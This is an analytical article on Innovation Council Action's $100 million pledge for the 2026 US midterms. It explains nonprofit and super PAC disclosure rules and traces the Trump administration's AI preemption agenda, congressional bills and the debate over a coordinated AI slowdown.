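# Innovation Council Action and its $100 million pledge for the 2026 US midterms

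## What Innovation Council Action is and which spending rules apply to it

Innovation Council Action is an American nonprofit that promotes President Donald Trump's policies on artificial intelligence. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, founded and leads it. News broke on 29 March 2026 that the group planned to spend more than $100 million on that year's midterm elections, supporting candidates who favor deregulation and opposing those who want stricter AI rules (Macias, 2026, *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*, Fox News). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, endorsed it. *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, published by the AI news site Transformer, reported that a search of federal records almost three months later found no election spending by the group.

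The midterms on 3 November 2026 decided which party would control the House and the Senate. Republicans held both beforehand, but Democrats won both (Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*). Their majorities begin early in 2027.

AI companies care who holds those seats because Congress is still deciding how far to regulate their products. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers and a handful of executives and investors had given political groups more than $180 million ahead of the vote. That total includes money from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has funded a network that supports AI safeguards, so some of these donors were trying to defeat what others were funding. The Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, therefore oversimplifies when it treats the total as one industry paying for the rules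 it prefers.

Much of the dispute concerns preemption, the principle that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Macias noted that Trump wants a single federal framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws. Both chambers of Congress would have to pass a law creating that framework, so a company that dislikes one state's AI law has a reason to care about House races in other states.

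### The 501(c)(4) and the super PAC

Innovation Council Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of tax-exempt organization. The IRS requires a 501(c)(4) to work primarily for "social welfare", meaning the common good of a community, and forbids it from passing its earnings to private insiders. Lobbying for laws relevant to its program counts as social welfare and may be its main activity. Supporting or opposing candidates does not count, but the organization may do some of it as long as it is not the primary activity. It may owe tax on the money it spends this way.

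The threshold for "primary" is unclear. Transformer takes the rule to mean that election spending may not make up the majority of the group's work. The IRS's summary of the rule gives no percentage, and others have asked how to measure campaign activity, for example by dollars or by staff time. On Transformer's reading, a group that spent a total of $100 million could put a little under half of it into campaigns, and the rest would have to go to lobbying, policy advertising and similar work. To spend the full $100 million on campaigns, Budowich's group would need either a total budget of more than $200 million or a separately funded political committee.

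Individuals, companies and other nonprofits can all give to a 501(c)(4), and federal law doesn't limit how much. The group generally doesn't have to disclose its donors to the public. For example, one of the leaders of Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the center of the pro-safeguards network, told Axios that it had more than $50 million on hand in April 2026 (*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*). Its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million. Election spending whose original donors stay hidden is commonly called "dark money", a label that fits groups on both sides of the AI debate.

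A super PAC works under nearly the opposite disclosure rule. It is a political committee that exists to spend on elections, and it must register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within 10 days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a calendar year. The FEC collects and publishes reports of federal campaign money. According to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, individuals, corporations, unions and other political committees may give a super PAC unlimited sums. Political Law Briefing's *Setting up and operating a federal super PAC* adds that individual donors must be citizens or green card holders. The committee may not give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them.

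A super PAC can raise any amount but must itemize each donor who gives more than $200 in a year. Committees can file monthly or quarterly, according to the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports*. For quarterly filers, the last report before the general election was due on 22 October and covered money received through 14 October. The next was due on 3 December, so a donor who waited until 15 October to give could stay out of those reports until a month after the vote.

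Even so, outsiders can learn a great deal from one such filing. Axios used the first-quarter 2026 report from Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry super PAC network, to establish that the network had raised $25 million and had about $51 million left in the bank. All of the $25 million came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Outsiders could not get the same information about Innovation Council Action.

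A 501(c)(4) may also give money to a super PAC, which must then list the nonprofit as the donor. The public usually cannot find out where the nonprofit got the money.

### What counts as election spending

How much a 501(c)(4) must report depends on what its advertisements say, where they run and how close the election is.

The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines an independent expenditure as spending on a communication that expressly urges the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate and is not coordinated with any candidate or party. Phrases such as "Smith for Congress" count as express urging. An ad without such phrases also counts if a reasonable person could only read it as a call to elect or defeat a candidate, whatever the sponsor intended. There is no limit on the amount, but foreign nationals and federal contractors may not make independent expenditures.

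An ad counts as coordinated if an outsider pays for it, its content falls into one of several election-related categories, and it involved a certain kind of contact. For example, a campaign may have asked for the ad or helped decide its audience or timing, or a consultant who had worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days may have brought inside information about its plans. The test concerns dealings with a candidate, a party committee or their agents over a particular communication, so friendly relations with the White House do not by themselves meet it.

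Under the rules in the FEC's *Making electioneering communications*, an ad that names a candidate without urging a vote is an electioneering communication if it runs on broadcast, cable or satellite within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, and if at least 50,000 people in the candidate's district or state can receive it. Alliance for Justice, which advises nonprofits on advocacy law, gives the example of a radio ad in Indiana in late September with the line "Tell Senator Donnelly to vote no on Brett Kavanaugh". Although the ad is about a judge, it is an electioneering communication because Donnelly was running for reelection. An ad asking a senator on the 2026 ballot to support a national AI law would also have counted on television in October, but not on YouTube.

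Issue advocacy promotes a policy without urging a vote for or against anyone. A nonprofit can spend any amount on it without reporting to the FEC, unless the advocacy also meets the definition of an electioneering communication. *The New Campaign Finance Sourcebook* recounts the long dispute over the boundary between issue advocacy and express advocacy. That boundary matters here because a group could spend tens of millions of dollars on online videos praising American AI without filing a single FEC report.

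For a nonprofit that is not itself a political committee, the thresholds and deadlines for the 2026 general election come from the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*, *24-hour reports for independent expenditure filers* and *Electioneering communications periods*.

| Spending | Amount that triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expenditure, at any time | More than $250 on one election in a calendar year | Quarterly |
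| Independent expenditure, through 14 October | $10,000 or more on one election | 48 hours after the ad appears |
| Independent expenditure, 15 October to 1 November | $1,000 or more on one election | 24 hours after the ad appears |
| Electioneering communication, 4 September to 3 November | More than $10,000 in a calendar year | 24 hours after the ad appears |
| Other issue advocacy | None | None |

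The 24-hour and 48-hour reports give the payee, date, amount, purpose and candidate, so an outsider can follow a nonprofit's open campaigning almost as it happens. But the reporting deadline runs from when the public can see the ad, so the group does not have to report airtime it has contracted for but not yet used.

The FEC once required a nonprofit to name only the donors who had given toward the specific independent expenditure in the report. Hardly anyone earmarks a gift so narrowly, so reports routinely listed no donors. A federal court struck down that rule in 2018 after the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington sued, and the ruling survived appeal, according to the FEC's *Appeals court affirms invalidation of disclosure rule in Crossroads GPS v. CREW* (2020). Under the guidance that the FEC (2018) issued in response, a nonprofit that makes more than $250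 in independent expenditures must name everyone who gave it more than $200 in the year to influence federal elections.

That is stricter, but whether a donor must be named depends on the purpose of the gift. A large gift for lobbying or for the group's general work is not a "contribution" under election law, so the donor can remain anonymous. Donors who must be named appear only in the quarterly reports, and Inside Political Law's *FEC issues new guidance on donor disclosure for entities making independent expenditures* (2018) pointed out that this could delay disclosure until months after an election.

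The rule for electioneering communications has a similar gap. Under a 2007 FEC regulation, corporations have to name only donors of $1,000 or more who gave to further such communications. In an example in the FEC's *Electioneering communications*, a company president takes $15,000 from a friend to make a radio ad that mentions a senator, and the company has to report the friend's name, address and gift. If the friend had put the money into the company's general funds instead, his name could have stayed off the form.

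### The annual tax return and the state of enforcement

A 501(c)(4)'s activity outside these categories becomes public, if at all, through its annual tax return, Form 990. The public first learns from this return how much the group raised and spent in total, but not who its donors were. Since final Treasury regulations in May 2020, a 501(c)(4) has had to report to the IRS only the amount each substantial contributor gave, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting donors names to IRS no longer required for certain nonprofits* (2020). The group keeps the names and addresses, and the IRS can ask for them in an examination.

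The return also comes late. According to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*, an organization that uses the calendar year must file by 15 May of the next year, but gets six more months if it asks. If Innovation Council Action uses the calendar year, its 2026 return could arrive as late as 15 November 2027, more than a year after the midterms.

Until then, FEC filings are the best check on the pledge, though their usefulness depends partly on how well the FEC is functioning. The agency needs four commissioners to approve enforcement actions and has had too few since 1 May 2025. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that on 2 December 2026 it still had two commissioners and a backlog of more than 300 cases, although the Senate was about to vote on two more nominees. The agency's chair, Broussard (2026), stressed in *Statement on One Year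 Without Quorum* that staff have continued to review reports and publish data. But the Brennan Center warned that without a quorum the commission cannot act against those who ignore the reporting requirements.

Finding nothing in the FEC's database is therefore good evidence that a law-abiding group has done no reportable spending, but it is weaker evidence if the group might risk not filing a required report. The database also doesn't cover online issue advocacy or races for governor and state legislature, for which each state keeps its own records.

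No single set of public accounts shows what Innovation Council Action did with its money, or whether it ever had $100 million. Because the nonprofit hides its donors, researchers have to compare what it and its allies said in public with official documents, insiders' accounts, election and company filings, online posts that investigators have traced, election results, and surveys.

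## What the group promised in public

Axios, The New York Times and Fox News reported the launch of Innovation Council Action on Sunday 29 March 2026, and Bloomberg followed on Monday. Fox reported that the group had opened an office in Washington and had been raising money since late 2025.

The $100 million was the amount Budowich's group meant to spend. Neither Macias nor Birnbaum (2026), in Bloomberg's *Group plans $100 million Midterm effort to back Trump AI agenda*, reported how much it had raised. That week, a spokesperson for Public First Action said that it had already raised its roughly $50 million and run ads thanking three members of Congress for their records on AI, according to ABC News' *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms* (2026).

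Some coverage treated the pledged money as already in hand. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* described Budowich as having "a boatload of AI cash", although it also said there was no information about the group's donors. Transformer was more careful and called the war chest "claimed".

The $100 million pledge put the group in the top tier of AI spenders from its first day. Birnbaum noted that Leading the Future had promised more than $100 million, and Macias put the expected spending of a Meta-backed super PAC at roughly $65 million. To spend the full amount between the announcement and election day, Innovation Council Action would have had to average about $3.2 million a week.

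Budowich told Fox that "the cavalry is coming" to help policymakers who side with Trump, and that it would "hold accountable the ones who don't". "Policymakers" is broader than "candidates" because it includes senators whose seats were not up in 2026 and officials who never run for office. The help could have been thank-you ads like Public First Action's, and "accountable" could mean anything from a bad grade on a list to a well-funded primary opponent.

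Budowich judged lawmakers of either party by their loyalty to Trump on AI. Popular Information described the group as dedicated to boosting Republicans, and in most general election races it probably would have done that. But taken literally, his warning also covered any Republican who wanted to leave state AI laws alone. Such a threat is strongest in a primary, where Republican voters can replace an incumbent without handing the seat to the Democrats. Transformer pointed out in June that the group had missed primaries in which Leading the Future had spent more than $22 million and Public First more than $13 million.

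### What the $100 million was supposed to buy

The reports broadly agree on the sum. They differ on what it was for and when the group would spend it.

| Report | Sum | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macias, Fox News | More than $100 million | The 2026 midterms | Supporting candidates who favor deregulation, opposing those who want stricter AI rules |
| The New York Times | At least $100 million | This year | The group's activities, including advocacy for White House policy guidelines |
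| Birnbaum, Bloomberg | $100 million | During the midterms | Promoting the administration's AI agenda |
| Popular Information | $100 million | The 2026 midterms | Boosting Republican candidates |

"More than $100 million" and "at least $100 million" hardly differ. The purpose of the money and the period for spending it matter much more, because they determine what would count as breaking the pledge.

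Suppose the group had spent $60 million before the election on lobbying, staff, events and online videos, and then $40 million in December on ads urging Congress to pass a national AI law. It would have done everything the Times described. By Birnbaum's account it would have fallen $40 million short, since that money came after the midterms. And it would have failed completely by Macias's, because no candidate would have had any help from it. (Macias's opening sentence is a little looser than this. It has the group entering the midterms with plans to spend more than $100 million, which does not strictly put every dollar into races. But the headline calls the plan a "midterm spending push", and most readers would have taken it that way.)

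Outsiders can check most of Macias's version against FEC filings by election day. The Times's version will take longer to check because it gave the group another eight weeks after the vote to meet the pledge. The first document likely to show whether the group met it is its tax return for 2026.

Three days after the election, Hashim (2026) recalled the pledge to spend $100 million on the midterms in a Transformer article, *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, and concluded that the money "never materialized". That is a reasonable judgment on the pledge as Fox reported it, because Transformer had found no federal election spending and no gifts to other political committees. It is less secure for the pledge as the Times reported it, because spending on the group's activities would count, including the newly registered lobbyist and sponsored event that Hashim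 mentions. Those two would have to be extraordinarily expensive to account for much of $100 million, but nobody outside the group knows what else it paid for.

The group may have told every reporter the same thing, and the differences may have arisen when the reporters wrote it up. Macias, Birnbaum and Popular Information all quoted Budowich or Sacks, but none of those quotations contains the figure. They also tended to write of "plans", and failing to carry out a plan is less serious than breaking a promise.

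In June, Transformer asked about the closure of Innovation Council PAC, a political committee that had listed the same website as the group. A spokesperson replied that reporting on the group's spending and structure "remains accurate" and had never been tied to that committee. Almost three months after the launch, the group therefore still stood by the $100 million and by several different accounts of what the money would buy. It did not use this opportunity to say that Fox had overstated its plans for the midterms.

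"Structure" presumably included the super PAC that the group was expected to set up. Hashim traced that expectation to the Times's launch report. It counts in favor of the Fox version, since a nonprofit that meant to put $100 million into races would have wanted a super PAC.

It fits less well with Birnbaum's report that Budowich said he did not plan to reveal contributors' names. To keep them secret, the group would have had to route the campaign money through the nonprofit, whose tax status would then have required a total budget of more than $200 million. Nobody reported plans on that scale. The Times's version doesn't have this problem, which is some reason to think it is closer to what the group intended.

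### The scorecard

The group planned to grade lawmakers on how far they supported Trump's AI agenda and use the grades to decide whom to back. Reporters differed on how far along this was. Macias, relying on Axios, wrote on 29 March that the group had already developed a scorecard ranking lawmakers. A day later Birnbaum wrote that it was still compiling its scorecards. In mid-April Axios described a plan to use a scorecard to choose whom to support and oppose. These accounts could all be true if the group had settled on a method in March and was still adding lawmakers.

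Advocacy groups of all kinds publish legislative scorecards. A group typically picks some votes, bills or public statements, marks each legislator for or against its position, and turns the marks into a grade or percentage. Macias, Birnbaum and Axios did not report which votes or statements Innovation Council Action would count, how it would weight them, or what score would lead it to run ads about a lawmaker.

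Those choices would have mattered because a lawmaker can support some parts of the agenda and not others. Besides preemption, Trump wants faster construction of data centers and policies that keep the United States ahead of China. A Republican from a state with its own AI law might support data centers but oppose preemption. That Republican would rate as a moderate ally if the scorecard averaged the issues, but would become a target if preemption carried most of the weight.

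Birnbaum wrote that the group would use its scorecards of lawmakers to assess candidates, but most challengers and most people running for open seats have no voting record in Congress. The group would have needed another way to judge them, such as a questionnaire or an interview, and nobody reported that it had one.

No scores appear to be public. Neither Transformer's June investigation nor Hashim's article of 6 November mentions any. The group could have posted scores on its own website without the press noticing, or shown them privately to donors and members of Congress. A private scorecard can still guide spending, but it does much less to hold anyone accountable, since voters cannot react to a grade they never see. Publishing the scores would also have been about the cheapest thing on the group's list, so a shortage of money would not explain their absence. That makes it a little more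 surprising than the absence of expensive television ads.

### From "hoaxes" to listening

At launch the group's website had little content, and Popular Information found that most of it came from the Trump White House. Birnbaum quoted the site's promise to "unleash American innovation and American prosperity", a goal that nearly any business lobby would endorse.

The group also created a series of much blunter web pages, which it later took offline. They dismissed concerns about AI taking people's jobs, data centers' energy use, and AI safety as "hoaxes". Popular Information found the pages in Bing's search index.

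Search engines index pages they can reach on the open web, and they may keep listing a page for a while after its owner deletes it. The Bing listing is therefore decent evidence that the pages were once public, but it does not show who approved the text or how long it was up. The group has not publicly explained why it removed the pages. Someone may have uploaded an early draft by mistake, or the pages may have been the intended message until someone senior read them and objected.

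There was an obvious reason for second thoughts about the word "hoax". On the Monday after the launch, Birnbaum reported, Quinnipiac released a poll in which more than half of Americans thought that AI would likely do more harm than good. Calling such worries a hoax would have told a large part of the electorate that it had fallen for a trick. A campaign for the same policies could instead acknowledge the concerns and argue that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, or that technology companies should pay for the power their data centers use.

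By August the group had softened its public tone. It sponsored an AI policy event with Breitbart News, a conservative outlet, where Budowich talked about China, jobs, and listening to communities on electricity and water. Hashim noted that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also spoke at the event.

The clearest contrast with the deleted pages is on energy. Those pages treated towns' concerns about their electricity supply as a hoax, while at the event the group promised to listen to them. But listening commits the group to very little, because a company can hear out every resident and still build the data center as planned. One event, paid for by the group and held with a friendly outlet, is not enough to show a change of policy.

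China is the most consistent part of the group's message. Budowich told Fox in March that America would win the AI race against China, "period", and China came up again in August. Talking about a race also supports the rest of the message, since almost any regulation can be presented as a handicap.

The group still opposed restrictions on AI, but its argument about safety seems to have changed. In the autumn some AI companies asked the government to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Sacks objected that this would lead to "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and Hashim found the group repeating the point on social media. This is a more serious argument than "hoax", because someone can believe that AI is dangerous and still worry that the biggest companies will write the safety rules to keep out competitors.

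Trump, whom the group supports, was still dismissing AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Then, on 29 September, he signed an accord with leading AI executives on the safety of the most advanced models. Because the group promises to stand with the president, it has to accommodate both positions. It seems to have become more careful about how it spoke to people worried about their electricity and water, without much changing what it wanted from Congress.

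All these statements are decent evidence of whom the group wanted to help and how it hoped to persuade people, but they are very little evidence of how much money it had. A group has a reason to announce a large figure whether or not it has the money, because a lawmaker who believes that $100 million is coming may behave differently. The announcement did give the group some credibility. In mid-April, Axios predicted that it would be "a key player in the elections", without reporting that it had spent anything. The same article included Leading the Future's claim that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Reporters could compare that figure with FEC filings, which they could not do with Budowich's.

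## What official documents show about the AI agenda the group defends

Innovation Council Action promised to support lawmakers who backed Trump on AI. The White House had already set out most of his AI agenda in an action plan in July 2025, an executive order that December, and recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026, nine days before the group launched. These documents are vague in places but far more specific than the group's website.

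### The Action Plan and the failed attempts of 2025

The introduction to the Action Plan, reproduced on Ernest Chiang's blog, carries the names of Sacks, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, and Marco Rubio as national security adviser. In the speech announcing the plan, Trump called for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states", according to *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that supports the idea.

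An action plan cannot override state law, so this one relied on federal money. Under its main passage, quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025), AI-related federal funds should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations", but Washington should also respect states' right to pass "prudent laws". The White House budget office was to make sure agencies considered a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they awarded discretionary funding.

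The plan did not define "burdensome" or "prudent". Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports complained, in a statement quoted by TechTarget, that states could not tell which funds they might lose. Legislators would have had to guess whether passing an AI bill would cost their state funding, and that uncertainty alone may have discouraged some bills.

Congress had just rejected a much stronger measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the House had passed as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it at the start of July 2025. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. An attempt to put such a rule into the annual defense bill also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused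 on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

Republicans controlled both chambers throughout. Preemption therefore had a problem inside the president's own party, which helps explain why Budowich's threat covered Republicans too.

### The executive order against state AI laws

With Congress stuck, Trump turned to federal agencies. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He complained that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also said that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct outside their borders. His example of bias was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". He said it might make models give false results to avoid treating protected groups differently.

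The order did not cancel any state law. It told agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of the remaining money in a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allowed.
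- Agencies had to consider whether they could withhold other grants from a state with such a law unless it agreed not to enforce the law while it received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

Trump also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state law. The reasoning seems to be that if a state makes a company alter its model's truthful answers, it forces the company to deceive customers, which federal law forbids, so federal law overrides the state law. Judges may not accept this, because they would have to agree that a fairness rule makes a model's output untruthful and that a general ban on deception can displace a state's civil rights policy.

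The order directed Sacks and Kratsios to draft a law for Congress. Their draft could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most aspects of data centers, or a state's own use of AI. These exceptions restrict only the draft. Nothing in the order prevents the task force from suing over a state's child-safety law, although such a suit would be unpopular.

The Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Andreessen Horowitz, the main funder of Leading the Future, influenced the order. The Project campaigns against corporate influence in government and is openly hostile to the people it lists. If the report is right, the president's agenda on state laws was already close to what that network wanted.

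### Which state laws the March 2026 framework would displace

The White House published the recommendations to Congress as its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that the White House had set out strategy in earlier documents but was now asking Congress to legislate. The White House wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and it gave some guidance on which laws those were.

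| Kind of state law | What the White House asked Congress to do |
|---|---|
| Regulation of AI development | Preempt |
| Undue burdens on using AI for something that would be lawful without it | Preempt |
| Penalties on developers for other people's unlawful use of their models | Preempt |
| General laws against fraud, or protecting children and consumers | Leave alone |
| Zoning laws that determine where data centers can go | Leave alone |
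| Rules for the state's own use of AI | Leave alone |

California would probably lose much or all of SB 53, which The Decoder described as an AI transparency law with new disclosure rules and whistleblower protections from 2026. Disclosure rules for AI developers are hard to separate from regulation of AI development, but the state might be able to defend the whistleblower protections as ordinary employment law.

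The Colorado law is less clear. An employer may lawfully sort job applications by hand, so duties that apply only when the employer uses software to sort them could count as an undue burden on using AI. But if the software rejected applicants because of their race, Colorado could still apply its general discrimination law.

A town that didn't want a data center would keep whatever power its state's zoning law gave it to refuse one. The White House also asked Congress to ensure that new data centers did not raise household electricity bills. Innovation Council Action had called worries about data centers' energy use a "hoax" on its web pages, which was inconsistent with the president's published policy.

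The White House proposed replacing the state laws with fairly light federal ones. Under the proposal, Congress would rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new body to regulate AI. Congress would also make sure that national security agencies have the expertise to understand what the most advanced models can do, and that they plan for the risks in consultation with developers. Developers would not have to test a model before releasing it or report an accident afterwards.

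### The case for one federal standard, and the case against

Supporters' main argument is about cost. A company that sells one product nationwide has to check it against every state's rules, and a large company can spread its legal bills over many more customers than a start-up can. Developers also typically train a model once and offer it everywhere, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rules for the whole country. The White House made a version of this point when it called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

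They also cite competition with China. R Street describes an "AI Cold War" in which the United States should follow a "try-first" policy, letting companies experiment with little regulation beforehand. On this view, if American companies spend months on legal compliance and Chinese companies don't, the United States could lose a technology that matters for its security.

These arguments are stronger against some state laws than others. Differing state rules on hiring software would be a real burden for a small company that sells it. But few start-ups train the most advanced models, so compliance costs are a weaker reason to preempt a law aimed at the companies that do. The argument about China depends on how much a law slows companies down, and publishing safety information probably takes much less time than waiting for a license.

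The main objection is that states would lose their safeguards before federal ones existed, leaving nobody to enforce rules on AI development in the meantime. Congress can preempt state laws in a few sentences, but writing federal rules to replace them takes much longer, and Congress may never finish.

Supporters can reply that people would still be protected, since the White House wanted to keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. It also proposed new federal duties, such as requiring AI services likely to attract minors to check users' ages and include features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm.

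That is a fair reply for many everyday harms. It is less convincing for the risks that laws like SB 53 address, because prosecutors usually use fraud and consumer laws after someone has been hurt, while disclosure rules are meant to reveal dangers earlier. The federal proposals contain no equivalent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the most advanced models are dangerous enough to need their own rules, and people who think they aren't lose little under the White House plan.

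### How well "deregulation" describes the agenda

Fox and the Washington Examiner both called the agenda "deregulation". The Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* summed up the Action Plan as deregulation, infrastructure investment and "ideological influence of AI systems". The plan did direct agencies to find and repeal rules that could hold back AI, including environmental ones.

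But influencing the ideology of AI systems is hardly deregulation. The plan also prioritized interpretability (research into how models work internally), evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity, according to the summary in *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents. Most of that is government research and testing, which places few obligations on companies. The March recommendations did include some binding rules, such as the duties toward minors and a possible federal law against unauthorized digital replicas of people's voices and faces.

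The White House wanted to remove state rules on the development of advanced models without replacing them with federal ones, so "deregulation" is accurate enough for that part of its agenda. The term is misleading on child safety, where the Trump administration asked for new regulation. A candidate could favor age checks for chatbots and higher costs for data center owners and still agree with the White House.

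### What Congress did with preemption in 2026

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft "Trump America AI Act" on 18 March, two days before the White House published its recommendations. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft generally reflected the White House's priorities but differed in its treatment of copyright and developers' liability, and in its proposal to repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post.

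On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill they had written together, the Great American AI Act, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would block state laws on AI development for three years. The draft ran to 269 pages and would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

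The draft was a serious attempt to answer the objection about lost safeguards. States would lose their powers over AI development only temporarily, and the biggest developers would face outside audits during that time. The draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). The White House's own recommendations included neither a time limit on preemption nor audits.

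Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the proposal within hours, and that labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group told Roll Call that the proposal did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Trahan's support had evidently not won over her party, and Republicans, acting mostly on their own, had already failed twice to pass preemption.

McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that by September lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development, though perhaps not quickly. On 28 September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election.

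By early December, Congress had still not preempted state AI laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (7 December), Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to continue after the midterms but said the new Congress might produce a federal standard. Since Democrats will control both chambers, a bill that preempts state laws and offers little in return looks less likely than it did when the group launched. A trade like the one Obernolte and Trahan proposed still seems possible.

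### Sacks's case against a coordinated slowdown

Trump's officials at first treated AI safety mostly as an excuse for bad regulation. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

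The Decoder reported that Sacks made the same accusation against Anthropic later that year, alleging a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", apparently because the company supported SB 53. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the criticism "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration on many issues. Innovation Council Action repeated an argument Sacks had made about a year earlier when it warned of "regulatory capture" in autumn 2026.

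By May 2026, the administration was no longer united behind that view, and the White House was preparing an executive order to regulate the most advanced models. According to the Revolving Door Project, Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg reportedly persuaded Trump to drop the order, and he later issued a version with softer requirements. If so, Sacks still had considerable influence over the policy two months after he stopped serving as czar.

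In August, Sacks said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers. Amodei replied that whether regulation helps or restrains big companies depends on its content. Fortune (2026) reported his claim that Anthropic tries hard to write proposals that put the companies with the most advanced models at a disadvantage. This is a reasonable answer to a blanket charge of regulatory capture, but each proposal has to be checked separately, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result.

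The argument became more urgent in September, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and set off a new push for AI legislation. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* he said, "I think this is becoming a panic". He did acknowledge some risk, describing Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon" in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In the same article, he compared the wider alarm to that over climate change, another cause that he thought lacked the evidence to justify so much government intervention.

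His most detailed argument was about Anthropic and OpenAI's request for help slowing AI development. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but companies that agree to slow down together risk a lawsuit, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. The two companies therefore wanted an antitrust exemption, along with a government approval process for new models.

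Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks thought the exemption would let them "form a cartel". Sacks also objected that an approval process would supersede product liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue its maker. He argued that liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies.

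An agreement among the leading companies to hold back could indeed protect them from newer competitors, and so could an approval process that only large companies could afford. But Sacks also told the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and such an agreement between competitors might break antitrust law. Some senators evidently thought companies might need protection from that law. They had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defense bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

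Product liability is also hard to reconcile with the White House recommendations that Sacks had helped prepare in March, which sought to stop states from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. A developer might then face little liability under state law if a criminal used its model to attack a hospital's computers, even though this is the sort of harm that Sacks's comparison of Mythos to a cyber weapon suggests.

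### The accord, the task force and the auditors

Sacks's side did not win outright. On 29 September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the companies accepted four layers of controls on their most advanced models, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

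The "morally binding" accord was not legally binding. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the one-page document had no penalties or timeline, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but declined to sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

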